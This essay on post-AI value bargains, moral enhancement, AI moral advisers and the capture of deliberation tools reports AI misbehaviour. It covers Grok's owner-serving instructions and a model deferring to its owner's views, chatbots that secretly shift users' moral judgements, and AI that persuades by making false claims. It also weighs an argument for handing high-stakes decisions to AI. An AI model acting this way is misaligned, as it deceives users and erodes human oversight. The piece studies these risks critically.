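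Threats do the most harm on views that give bad things more weight than good things, such as suffering-focused views. Suppose that on one such view, using a unit of resources to cause harm is 100 times as bad as using it well is good. If people use 1 per cent of all resources to carry out threats and use the rest perfectly, the future is slightly worse than nothing on that view. Threats are similarly harmful on views that limit how good a future can be but not how bad. People who refuse on principle to threaten anyone may also lose much of what they own to people who will.

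Forethought thinks that preventing threats is worth considerable sacrifice, though it isn't sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them. People might accept one more readily while nobody knows who will be able to threaten whom. A faction that expects to be the strongest has less to fear from threats and more to gain by making them, so suffering reducers have a particular reason to seek such rules early.

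### When learning helps

If reflection led both factions to the same values, they would not need a compromise, because the winner would do what the loser wanted. In the square-root example, each faction would then get a value of 1 whoever won. Suppose the factions must either sign a compromise now and not reflect afterwards, or reflect without a compromise. Reflection is better for both if the chance of full convergence is above about 41 per cent. That is a lot to expect, given evidence that even careful reasoners with the same facts may end up with different values.

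Reflection might also make the winner more generous. If the winner gives up 1 per cent of the resources, its own value falls by only 0.005, while the loser's rises from 0 to 0.1. A winner that came to dislike its opponents a little less, as the voters in Dallas did, might give up that share without any agreement.

New trades can also become possible, but the loser needs something to offer. A defeated faction might discover that it wants only the mountains, which the winner hardly uses, but if the winner controls everything, it has no need to trade them away.

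Some bargains can survive even when everyone has complete knowledge. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a case in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulated copies of herself, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilizations, which everyone values. Each person's values are linear in the number of galaxies, and she values a galaxy of her own copies 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of flourishing civilizations. If everyone acts alone, each gets one galaxy of copies. If they all agree to create civilizations, each gets a million galaxies that she values a thousandth as much, so she is 1,000 times better off by her own standards.

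This is probably the best answer to the worry that linear views leave little room for trade. By comparison, Forethought notes that a hybrid good can at most double the value that each of two people with equal shares would get alone. But the agreement only works for people who share some aims and differ on others, since people with identical values don't need it and people with no values in common have nothing to fund together. Someone outside the agreement may also dislike what its members fund, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers.

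The agreement is also hard to reach voluntarily, because each owner would prefer the others to create civilizations while she makes copies of herself. One eccentric can block a contract that takes effect only if all million people sign. If 90 per cent is enough, each person can hope that the others will sign without her. Forethought also worries that people would alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared aim, so that nobody would ask them to contribute. It tentatively concludes that taxation works better. A democratic government could tax everyone for such aims, though a minority would then pay for things it didn't value.

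### Signing before reflecting

People could try to have both by signing an agreement first and reflecting afterwards. If the agreement holds, the two factions get 0.71 each if they still disagree after reflecting and 1 each if they come to agree. That is better than only signing or only reflecting.

Forethought's essay on early agreements makes this case for bargains about the world after advanced AI. In its main example, the United States and China each have a 50 per cent chance of gaining enough advantage to take nearly everything. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both countries value every tenfold increase equally, so a rise from 10 units to 100 matters as much as one from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is worth only as much to each country as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would give each 5,000. Both would accept an equal split unless one had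 more than about a 92 per cent chance of winning.

Forethought proves that in this model the gains from a deal shrink on average as the countries learn more, whatever the initial odds. The stronger country may still want to wait because its bargaining position could improve, but the weaker one can offer it a larger share for signing now. The proof assumes that both countries are rational and agree about the odds.

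People could also bet on moral questions. Suppose Ava thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the total view is correct, and that if it is, resources do 100 times as much good. Ben accepts the odds but has no strong moral view. Each has 50 units. He promises her all his units if the total view proves correct, and she promises him 6 of hers if it doesn't. Her expected value rises from 545 to about 1,040, and his rises from 50 to 50.4. Once they know the answer, one of them will no longer want the deal, so they have to agree to it before the question is settled by later reflection.

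They also need a judge, and Forethought suggests an AI system that both trust, with the wording of the question agreed in advance. This seems workable for a question with a clear answer. But an anti-realist may deny that there is anything for the judge to discover, and a believer may not accept its ruling on whether God exists.

The hardest part of a deal between great powers is making the winner keep it. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objected that powerful parties have often broken their promises once they could. Forethought's proposals include letting both countries grow in step, so that neither can gain much by cheating once, and building a joint AI-run force to enforce the terms. The SALT and START nuclear treaties relied on satellites and inspectors to catch cheating. But a country might be able to develop a decisive technology in secret,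 and its leaders might not trust an untested AI force to restrain them. Forethought is unsure whether such a deal is possible, but is "more hopeful than not".

Private deals can be hard to enforce. If future wealth arrives as a windfall, people must promise income they don't yet have, and courts in most common-law countries generally won't enforce such promises.

### Whether an early deal is a form of lock-in

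A power-sharing agreement prevents one kind of value lock-in, in which one side's values govern everything, but it may make the parties' control permanent. Suppose Britain and France had divided the world between them in 1750 and built machines to enforce the treaty forever. Both empires would have had better prospects by their own standards, but enslaved people would have had no part in the negotiations, and later abolitionists could have changed the empires' conduct only from within. Forethought argues that voluntary deals are good because all parties gain and nobody else loses. The claim that nobody else loses is doubtful when the parties are dividing up things others might have claimed, such as the stars.

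People may also agree to a deal before they understand what they are giving up. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became very rich. Someone who sold her claim to a galaxy could make the same mistake, and she would have less chance of earning the money back if machines did most of the work.

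One safeguard is to let a later judge cancel a deal that was plainly unwise when the parties made it. But the winner may also use this rule to escape the deal. If one faction comes to believe that the other's worship is an abomination, it will say that sharing power was a mistake from the beginning. A judge can try to separate poor reasoning from bad luck, but this is very hard when the parties disagree about what good moral reasoning is. An agreement that expires after 20 years lets the parties reconsider, but it may only postpone the contest, and both sides could spend those years preparing for it.

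Forethought also suggests capping what anyone can stake, at perhaps a tenth of their future claims. A similar limit would work well for the two factions. If they agree to guarantee the loser only a tenth of the resources, each faction's expected value rises from 0.5 to 0.63, which is almost two-thirds of the gain from an equal split. The winner is also less tempted to break the agreement, since doing so would raise its value only from 0.95 to 1, compared with 0.71 to 1 under an equal split. Linear views gain nothing from this guarantee, but it might be enough for a community that mainly wants to keep one valley.

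## What the moral enhancement debate teaches about AI advisers

People who sign an agreement first and reflect afterwards will probably do much of that reflection with AI's help. An adviser that improves its users' values seems to need some idea of which values are better, and people with different moral views disagree about that. Philosophers have faced this problem in the debate about moral enhancement, the deliberate attempt to make people morally better by drugs, training, technology or advice. The debate began with drugs, but several of its participants have since turned to software.

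### Motives that every view condemns

In *Moral Enhancement* (2008), Thomas Douglas looked for an improvement that no plausible moral theory would reject. He defined moral enhancement as a change that can be expected to give a person better motives overall. Philosophers disagree about whether the best motives come from reasoning, sympathy or both, so Douglas proposed weakening "counter-moral emotions", which interfere with both. His examples are aversion to a racial group and the impulse towards violence. A judge with a racial aversion may weigh the evidence unfairly without noticing, and may feel too little sympathy for the defendant.

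Even someone who thinks morality depends on reason alone could accept this. *A Kantian ethics approach to moral bioenhancement* points out that some emotions cloud moral judgement, so weakening them might help people reason. But Douglas claims only that weakening some emotions would be an improvement in some circumstances, and he admits that aggression can be the right response to an attack in the street.

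One person's better motives can also make other people behave worse. In Douglas's example, two fishermen, Jack and Jim, agree to limit their catches, and each can see the other's character. If Jack is a cheat, Jim keeps the agreement, because keeping it gets him 5 and breaking it gets him 1. If Jack becomes a man who always keeps his word, Jim breaks the agreement, because that gets him 11 instead of 10. With slightly different payoffs, Jack's improvement would have made Jim more honest, and Douglas doubts that moral enhancement would increase cheating overall. Still, a group that becomes more trustworthy through reflection may end up worse off if its neighbours don't reflect.

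### Cleverness, goodness and freedom

In a 2008 paper, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that moral enhancement is urgent because scientific progress lets ever smaller groups kill millions of people, and making people cleverer would speed this up. They concluded that if safe and effective moral enhancement is ever developed, it should be compulsory. John Harris quotes the paper's main claims in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010).

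A voluntary programme would leave a gap. Suppose one person in a million, or 8,000 of the world's eight billion people, would kill everyone if they could. If 99 per cent of people took an effective drug, and malicious people were as willing to take it as anyone else, 80 dangerous people would remain, but malicious people would probably be less willing.

Persson and Savulescu also claimed that it is easier to do great harm than great good. A gunman at Virginia Tech killed 32 people within minutes in 2007, and hardly anyone can save 32 lives that quickly. Harris replies that people sometimes do. In 2009 a passenger helped to stop a man setting off a bomb on an airliner carrying 290 people. Harris is right that such rescues happen, but the passenger could save so many people only because someone else was about to kill them.

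Harris thinks that moral enhancement must consist largely of better thinking. He argues that racial aversion, unlike a fear of spiders, usually rests on false beliefs that education can correct. He also doubts that a drug could weaken only the bad aversions, since one that weakened a man's hatred of another race might also weaken his hatred of someone who had tortured his family. Douglas (2011) replied in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* that Harris's objections show only that such treatment is sometimes wrong, though he admitted that further argument might make the worry about moral decline more serious. AI advisers could also weaken justified emotions, without drugs. A chatbot trained to calm angry users might calm a tenant who has good reason to be angry with her landlord.

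Harris's best-known objection concerns freedom. In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, God says he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris takes this to mean that there is no virtue in doing what you could not have avoided. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu answer with a dilemma. If people can be free even though causes fully determine their choices, enhancement just makes them choose well more often, as a morally perfect person already does. If freedom requires that nothing fully determines their choices, no enhancement can be completely effective, so some freedom to fall will remain.

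Persson and Savulescu also imagined a "God Machine", a computer that predicts everyone's decisions and prevents any decision to commit an atrocity. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu 2016) argues that the machine would leave people with extensive freedom, and that protecting victims justifies the freedom it takes away. Someone would still have to define an atrocity. An opponent of abortion might want the machine to close every abortion clinic, and a vegan might want it to close every slaughterhouse. If the machine only stopped people from acting, their motives would also be as bad as before. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* notes that such an intervention would not count as moral enhancement on Douglas's definition.

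### Direct and indirect enhancement

The philosopher Robert Sparrow objected in *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* (2014) that a society-wide programme would make the state take sides on disputed moral questions. He also thought it would threaten political equality, because if biologists could reliably identify some people as more moral than others, those people would seem to have a better claim to rule. Even a bogus science of enhancement might give authoritarians an excuse to take power.

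In *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement*, Schaefer (2015) tried to avoid the problem of disagreement by distinguishing two methods. Direct enhancement brings people's beliefs, motives or actions into line with what the enhancer thinks is right. Indirect enhancement makes people more likely to get moral questions right without specifying the answers. Giving jurors a drug that makes them merciful would be direct, and teaching them to notice when a lawyer's argument doesn't follow would be indirect.

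Schaefer's case against widespread direct enhancement comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. The enhancer may be wrong, and if the programme works, few dissenters will be left to point out the mistake. Even the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, a wise philosopher, persecuted Christians because he thought society needed a single doctrine. Schaefer adds that it is valuable for people to reason for themselves and hold their own convictions.

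Choosing a trait that everyone admires does not help either. Most people favour altruism, but the designer of an altruism drug would have to decide how much altruism morality demands and what counts as a benefit to others.

An enhancer might instead teach only methods of reasoning that tend to make people altruistic. Schaefer thinks this has the same faults as direct enhancement, because the enhancer chose the methods for the conclusions they produce. By the same reasoning, developers who keep rewriting an AI adviser's questions until more users become vegetarians are campaigning for vegetarianism. They can fairly call their method indirect only if they would keep it when it moved users away from their own views.

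Schaefer concedes that even indirect enhancement isn't completely neutral, because people can disagree about which ways of thinking are reliable. He also recommends helping people do what they already believe is right. This would be good on most moral views if people's considered judgements are usually better than their temptations, but it would make people who sincerely believe in persecuting others more dangerous.

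### Are empathy, impartiality and consistency neutral?

In *Procedural Moral Enhancement* (2016), Schaefer and Savulescu name six capacities that should make anyone's moral judgements more reliable. They adapt the list from a 1951 paper in which John Rawls described competent moral judges without saying what such judges would conclude.

| Capacity | What it involves | Who might object |
|---|---|---|
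| Logical competence | Noticing contradictions and what one's beliefs imply | People who would rather keep two convictions they can't reconcile |
| Conceptual understanding | A clear grasp of ideas such as killing or justice | People who fear that analysis weakens ideas such as sacrilege |
| Empirical competence | A good memory and knowledge of relevant facts | Believers whose fixed commitments include disputed factual claims |
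| Openness | Willingness to change one's mind for good reasons | Believers who think that doubt itself is a fault |
| Empathy | Understanding what other people experience | People who think some grave wrongs have no victim |
| Avoidance of bias | Ignoring whatever is morally irrelevant | People who think loyalty is relevant where others call it bias |

Schaefer and Savulescu chose empathy over sympathy. Sympathy includes a wish to relieve suffering, so promoting it would assume that suffering ought to be relieved. They use "empathy" to mean only an understanding of someone's experience, which even a blackmailer may have. Other writers use the word differently, and *Could Moral Enhancement Interventions be Medically Indicated?* quotes a complaint that there are almost as many definitions of empathy as researchers who study it.

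Even this thin kind of empathy isn't quite neutral, because it gives people more evidence about some wrongs than others. A person can learn something about battery farming by imagining being a battery hen, but she can't learn what is wrong with desecrating an empty shrine this way, because a shrine has no feelings to imagine. More empathy would therefore probably help suffering-focused views more than views on which the worst sins are against God.

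Impartiality is harder still. Schaefer and Savulescu treat it as uncontroversial that nobody should favour relatives in public matters. But when a duke praised a man for testifying that his father had stolen a sheep, Confucius replied that in his own country fathers and sons covered up for each other, and that this was honest. Schaefer and Savulescu also offer a more neutral definition, on which people are biased only if they are influenced by something they themselves consider irrelevant. By that definition, a sincere racist who thinks race is relevant isn't biased. They accept this drawback because they think that such people are now rare and that most racial bias occurs in people who reject it.

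Consistency seems the safest of the three, since two contradictory beliefs can't both be right. The standard counterexample is Huckleberry Finn, who thinks he ought to return his friend Jim, a runaway slave, to Jim's owner, but can't bring himself to do it. A more consistent Huck might have turned Jim in. Schaefer and Savulescu hope that better knowledge and a fuller understanding of Jim's suffering would have changed his principles instead. They add that even if people are as likely to resolve a contradiction the wrong way as the right way, resolving it at least removes a combination of beliefs that had to be wrong.

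That second reply is weaker than it looks. Suppose Huck believes that all runaway slaves should go back to their owners and that Jim should go free. If he tosses a coin to decide which belief to change to fit the other, he is equally likely to end up right about both or wrong about both. On average he still has one right belief out of two, but he was going to help Jim, and now there is a 50 per cent chance that he won't.

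### Advisers that reason and advisers that ask

Alberto Giubilini and Savulescu applied the idea to software in *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018). Their adviser would take the user's own moral principles, gather the relevant facts and work out what those principles recommend, without the user's haste or self-interest. For example, a Muslim user might ask whether an investment fund was acceptable, and the adviser might find that it owned part of a brewery.

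Believers could use such an adviser without questioning their faith, so it suits reflection that keeps some commitments fixed. But it would give equally careful help to people with bad principles, such as a landlord who wanted tenants of only one race.

In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers favored a Socratic assistant that would mainly ask questions and leave the conclusions to the user. It might ask the shopkeeper why he objects to the brewery but not to a hotel that sells beer. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* develops the idea under the name SocrAI. The system would be neutral about substantive values but committed to open, rational discussion. Its questions would test some of the capacities that Schaefer and Savulescu list.

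A system that only asks questions can still influence the answers. "What does the lobster feel?" and "What did your grandmother teach you about waste?" are both fair questions for a cook, but they will probably lead her in different directions. A traditionalist might also object to being asked for a reason at every step.

### A machine that disagrees

CONSIDER, a prototype from the University of Oxford, gives the user an opponent. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, 2026) designed it for subjects such as abortion, immigration and war, which people often avoid discussing with anyone who disagrees with them.

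The user picks a topic and narrows it to a concrete question. One AI agent asks what she believes, why, and how strongly, then writes a summary for her to correct. A second agent uses the summary to profile a realistic opponent, including commitments the opponent would not give up. It writes the profile before the debate so that the opponent's position doesn't drift towards the user's wording. A third agent argues from that profile and tries to find out whether the two sides disagree about facts or values. Finally, the system analyses the conversation and shows the user where the two sides agreed and which moral concerns mattered most.

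Following Mill, Hohnen-Ford and colleagues want users to understand their own views better, which users can do without giving those views up. They don't count a user becoming more moderate as a success, because someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale of opinion may have reconsidered, or may just be tired or deferring to the machine. This makes CONSIDER more neutral between views than tools that reward agreement, including those that draft a group's common ground.

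The design isn't entirely neutral, however. The final analysis assesses the user's "epistemic humility", meaning how far she admitted uncertainty and took counterarguments seriously. A nun who is certain of the Creed might do badly on this and not see it as a fault. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues acknowledge that the design assumes liberal ideals of individual autonomy and open debate, and might be counterproductive in cultures that don't share them.

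Sixteen experts tried the prototype in February 2026 and helped identify its risks. Users might come to prefer arguing with a machine to talking with people, or adopt its summary of their beliefs as their own. They might try to win instead of to understand, or become more entrenched in their views. Nobody has yet tested whether CONSIDER clarifies anyone's values. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues also cite the worry that an adviser that learns a user's principles may extend her existing commitments too cautiously and leave her less room to develop.

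Forethought has sketched less confrontational "angel-on-the-shoulder" tools, including its Socratic coach. These are meant to help people make everyday choices they would endorse on reflection. But an adviser to the novice monk would have to choose which of his possible later selves to serve.

### How well AI models reason about morality

An adviser also needs to be good at moral reasoning. *MOREBENCH* (2025) tests this with 1,000 moral dilemmas and 23,018 criteria for a good answer, written by 53 experts in moral philosophy. The criteria mostly concern the reasoning, for example whether a model identified everyone affected and explained how it weighed their interests. An AI judge checks which criteria each model's reasoning meets. Good arguments written by experts for opposite conclusions scored almost the same (0.53 and 0.55), which suggests that the test doesn't favour one side of each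 dilemma.

The 14 models tested met 81 per cent of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice but only 48 per cent of those for weighing moral considerations logically. Their scores had almost no correlation with their results in mathematics, coding or general knowledge. These models are now more than a year old and newer ones may do better, but we can't infer that from their progress in mathematics.

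A companion test asked models to reason within a given moral theory, as an adviser that used its owner's principles would have to.

| Theory | Average score |
|---|---|
| Kantian ethics | 65.9% |
| Utilitarianism | 64.8% |
| Aristotelian virtue ethics | 58.0% |
| Gauthier's contractarianism | 56.7% |

A follower of Aristotle might therefore get worse advice than a follower of Kant. But experts wrote separate criteria for each theory, so part of the gap may exist because some criteria were harder to meet. The companion test also covered a fifth secular theory, Scanlon's contractualism, but no religious one. Nearly 90% of the experts came from five English-speaking countries, so a high score would be weak evidence that a model could advise a rabbi or a Confucian.

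### The case for letting AI decide

Matthew Adelstein thinks AI advice won't be enough. Writing in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), he argues that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, and that their values should change as they reflect. He expects such systems to become more virtuous than people, much more intelligent, and quick enough to cope with rapid technological change. He also expects people to ignore moral advice they dislike. He thinks most would carry on as before if an AI told them that wild animal suffering mattered enormously.

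He thinks the stakes are very high. If there is a correct moral view, he thinks the AIs would probably find it and achieve a nearly ideal future. If there isn't, they would act like a parliament of the theories that people would hold after ideal reflection. He guesses that this compromise would be worth less than a tenth of the ideal, and that a future without any such guidance would be worth less than a tenth of the compromise.

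Adelstein would hand over power only under six conditions:

- There is strong evidence that the AIs aren't hiding dangerous motives.
- They are good at philosophy and sincerely interested in moral truth.
- They are willing to revise their values and don't want to lock them in.
- Their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
- They are intelligent enough for the decisions they take over, which for most decisions means far more intelligent than people.
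- They have a good record in less important matters, such as running a company, and have advised people on important ones.

The condition about philosophy is the hardest to check. Adelstein suggests designing tests and asking professional philosophers whether AIs surpass the best human philosophers. But philosophers' own judgements change with the order in which they read two cases, and a test like *MOREBENCH* measures whether reasoning is thorough, not whether its conclusion is true. Adelstein compares human control over a wiser AI to a beginner's veto over chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. Anyone can check that Carlsen wins his games, but events can't settle moral questions in the same way.

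Adelstein responds to the objection that handover would disenfranchise people by arguing that most future minds will probably be digital, and that people are likely to deny them any rights. Giving digital minds votes would itself transfer power to AI, since they could vastly outnumber humans. People could keep control of the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe. He also doubts that voting matters much apart from its results, and notes that few people object to excluding children from voting.

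Another answer is that people could ban cruelty to digital minds and keep power themselves, just as parliaments protect children without letting them govern. The way people treat animals gives Adelstein some reason to doubt that they would. But digital minds, unlike children, could be copied, so a company could make a million copies of one loyal voter. And on person-affecting views, the interests of minds that might never exist are no reason to take votes from people who already exist.

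Others may fear that AIs would reach alien values. Adelstein replies that human values will change beyond recognition anyway unless somebody locks them in, so strangeness isn't a special drawback of handing over to AIs. He adds that if something is truly worth caring about, a person's wiser self would care about it, which gives her a reason to care about it now. This should persuade a moral realist who wants to do whatever is right more than a woman who loves her own village and its festivals. She might accept that her great-grandchildren will change the festivals for their own reasons, but still object to a machine abolishing them, even if its reasons were better.

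If there is no moral truth, a parliament of theories may still not protect her. In Adelstein's example, half the seats go to the total view, 30 per cent to a person-affecting view and 20 per cent to a critical-level view, all of which are theories about when it is good to create lives. A religious or traditionalist view would get seats only if people still held it after ideal reflection, and its current followers may doubt that people would.

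Adelstein wants an early handover to be reversible, with a legal process that would let people take back control. The precaution is sensible, but it conflicts with his argument against a human veto. If people aren't wise enough to overrule an AI on a single decision, it is hard to see why they should be trusted to dismiss it altogether. If they are wise enough to dismiss it, they could probably be trusted with some vetoes too.

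### Adviser but not decider

Utilitarians have the least reason to insist that humans decide. If they are confident that an AI would produce better results, they should let it decide. People focused on reducing suffering could agree if they expected the AI to share their priorities.

On many other views, including the Catholic one, people could welcome an AI that advises them and still reject one that decides for them. A Kantian may think people must give themselves the moral law, and an Aristotelian may think they become wise by making decisions. On rights-based views, people may be entitled to govern themselves even if an AI would govern better. Some believers and traditionalists would accept only an adviser that left certain commitments alone. An anti-realist might let an AI act for her as a lawyer does, if it served her values and she could dismiss it.

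An AI adviser may end up making the decisions without anyone having agreed to it. For example, a hospital committee that has followed an AI's advice 500 times may stop reading the AI's reasons. *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou* quotes Harris's view that people who claim to act morally must be ready to defend what they do, and that "I just felt like it" is never enough. "The AI recommended it" is not an adequate defense either. To keep making its own decisions, the committee could write down its decision and reasons before it sees the AI's, and explain any change of mind in words that a patient's family could challenge.

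## Who controls the tools of deliberation

The case for reflection assumes that nobody steers the process towards a conclusion chosen in advance. Capture occurs when a party that controls a deliberation or its tools uses that control to steer the outcome. A hospital committee that records its own decision before consulting an AI can tell whether the AI changed the committee's mind, but not whether somebody designed the AI to do so.

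The woman who owned the valley gained from a survey because it was accurate about the orchid. Suppose her surveyor is a conservationist who always reports an orchid. If she believes him, she will keep the valley, which is worth 50 on average, when she could have had 60 by flooding it without a survey. If she knows that he always reports an orchid, she will ignore him and lose nothing. Good's theorem therefore protects people from slanted evidence only if they know how it is slanted.

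A tool can be slanted without capture. A Catholic may choose an adviser that openly reasons from Catholic teaching, but if its makers gave it to everyone and called it neutral, they would be steering people. A model may also lean one way unintentionally because of the text it learned from. This can affect users in the same way as capture, and it becomes capture if the owner discovers the lean and keeps it because he likes the results.

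*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that any system that structures people's interactions makes some actions easier and others harder, and over time shapes what people want. If so, nobody can build a perfectly neutral adviser. But users can still ask who chose an adviser's slant and whether they could have found out about it.

### Choosing the questions and the voters

Someone can steer a deliberation without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose a village must decide what to do with an old chapel, and its people fall into three equal groups.

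| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | Church | School | Hall |
| Parents | School | Hall | Church |
| Musicians | Hall | Church | School |

Suppose two-thirds of a village prefer a church to a school, two-thirds prefer a school to a hall, and two-thirds prefer a hall to a church. If the chairman holds a vote between two options and then puts the winner against the third, he can get any of the three by choosing which two go first. To get a church, he starts with the school against the hall. The school wins, then loses to the church. He can do this while everyone votes honestly and the briefing papers are fair.

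Developers have similar power when they ask the public how an AI system should behave. *Participatory Moral AI Is Not Neutral* (2026) examines projects that poll people on hypothetical dilemmas and train an AI on the combined votes. Before anyone votes, the developers choose which features of a case to ask about, which people to ask, and how to word the questions.

Suppose a hospital polls its town on who should get the last ventilator. If the questions mention only the patients' ages and chances of recovery, the principle of first come, first served can't win, however many people believe in it. Suppose also that the town has equal numbers of younger and older residents, and that 60 per cent of the younger and 20 per cent of the older want to favour younger patients. Overall, 40 per cent of the town supports favouring them. But if four-fifths of the people polled are young, as might happen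 in an online survey, the poll will show 52 per cent support. The developers might have chosen an online survey only because it was cheap.

A system's categories can settle a question even earlier. Mushkani's *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) points out that AI systems define what counts as a harm, a benefit or valid evidence. It uses the term "ontological flattening" for when developers convert a disputed meaning into a technical category that people treat as neutral. If a planning tool counts the demolition of a shrine as the loss of an £80,000 building, believers may take part in every stage of the discussion and still have no way to record their objection.

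### How well AI persuades

An adviser that talks to people can also change their opinions directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

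The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, were paid to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
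| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters still lost to the AI after coaching that let them practise against it and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. But when the researchers limited the AI to messages about as long and as slow as a debater's, it only tied with the coached debaters. It normally wrote 294 words at a time, almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The limits reduced its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

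Its advantage therefore seems to come largely from making more claims, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People's suspicion that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were inaccurate. A long reflection that relied on such conversations could favour whichever side made the most claims.

In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. Giving slightly more to charity is a much smaller change than changing religion, but the donations were real money.

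Among people whom the researchers questioned again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Someone who wanted to steer a society would therefore need repeated conversations, which an adviser that people consult daily would have. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether repetition makes the effect last.

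Equal access would not remove the danger, because even if every campaign could use the same AI, its supplier could still decide which positions it will argue for.

### Moral judgements, and whether people notice

An assistant can influence people without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to favour one answer. It affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a later survey.

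*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested moral judgements more directly. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. A chatbot then secretly tried to make lenient judges stricter and strict judges more lenient. On a nine-point scale, the lenient ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average, and the strict ones fell from 7.5 to 7.0. Both changes were still there two weeks later.

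The design leaves some doubt about the size of the effect. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle, and people who give an extreme rating often give a milder one the next time, even without a chatbot. The comparison cases started near the middle, so they would show little of this drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but a chatbot that pushed some people towards the extremes would have been a better test.

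Teng and colleagues infer that participants didn't notice the influence because they found the persuasive chatbot and a neutral one equally likeable and convincing. That is weak evidence, since people can like two speakers equally and still know which one is trying to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell people whether their partner was an AI or ask them to guess. Their finding that people couldn't spot false claims is better evidence that influence can go undetected.

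Noticing the bias may not be enough. Teng and colleagues cite a later study of biased writing assistants in which users' attitudes shifted even though the researchers had warned them about the bias. But not everyone gives in. One participant quoted in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) heard an AI give the opposite answer about a doctor's dilemma, reread the question and decided her own answer was more moral. Another thought the AI knew more about morality than he did.

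People may also trust an AI because it seems to have nothing to gain. In an experiment with 302 people, *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) found more support for using AI to check that others follow moral rules than for letting it make moral decisions. About a third of those considering the checking role mentioned the AI's lack of ulterior motives. But an AI's owner can have such motives even if the AI doesn't.

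### What owners and governments have done

A few lines of instructions can quickly change a chatbot's answers. In February 2025, users found that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had been instructed to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said that an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it.

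In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's instructions, review changes to them, and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised and said that an update, active for 16 hours, had made Grok echo users' extremist posts. It quoted some of the instructions that contributed, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Meanwhile, a newer version of Grok was searching for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. According to xAI, the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and should align itself with the company. If that account is right, a model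 can defer to its owner without anyone telling it to.

China's government controls content through general rules. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image, or promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred. A technical document from 2024 tells providers to test their models with two sets of questions. A model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second, which covers subjects such as China's political system and history. A company therefore can't comply by making its model refuse every political question.

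The United States took a narrower step with Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It covers only the language models that federal agencies buy, so companies can still sell other models to the public. The models must be truthful and ideologically neutral, and developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Companies can show compliance by disclosing documents such as a model's instructions.

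The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures, a fair example of developers putting another aim before accuracy. But it also gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, which supporters of those policies won't consider a neutral starting point. Any government that requires neutrality has to decide what counts as neutral, and its critics can call that decision steering.

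These cases show that owners and governments sometimes shape models' output, but not how far users' values changed as a result.

### Who might gain enough control

A single group that controlled most people's AI advisers could steer a whole society, whereas one slanted chatbot among many would only be a nuisance. In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), written for Forethought, Stefan Torges estimates a roughly 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future. He assumes that AI far more capable than people arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. That reliability would also make a slanted adviser more effective, since it would closely follow its owner's wishes.

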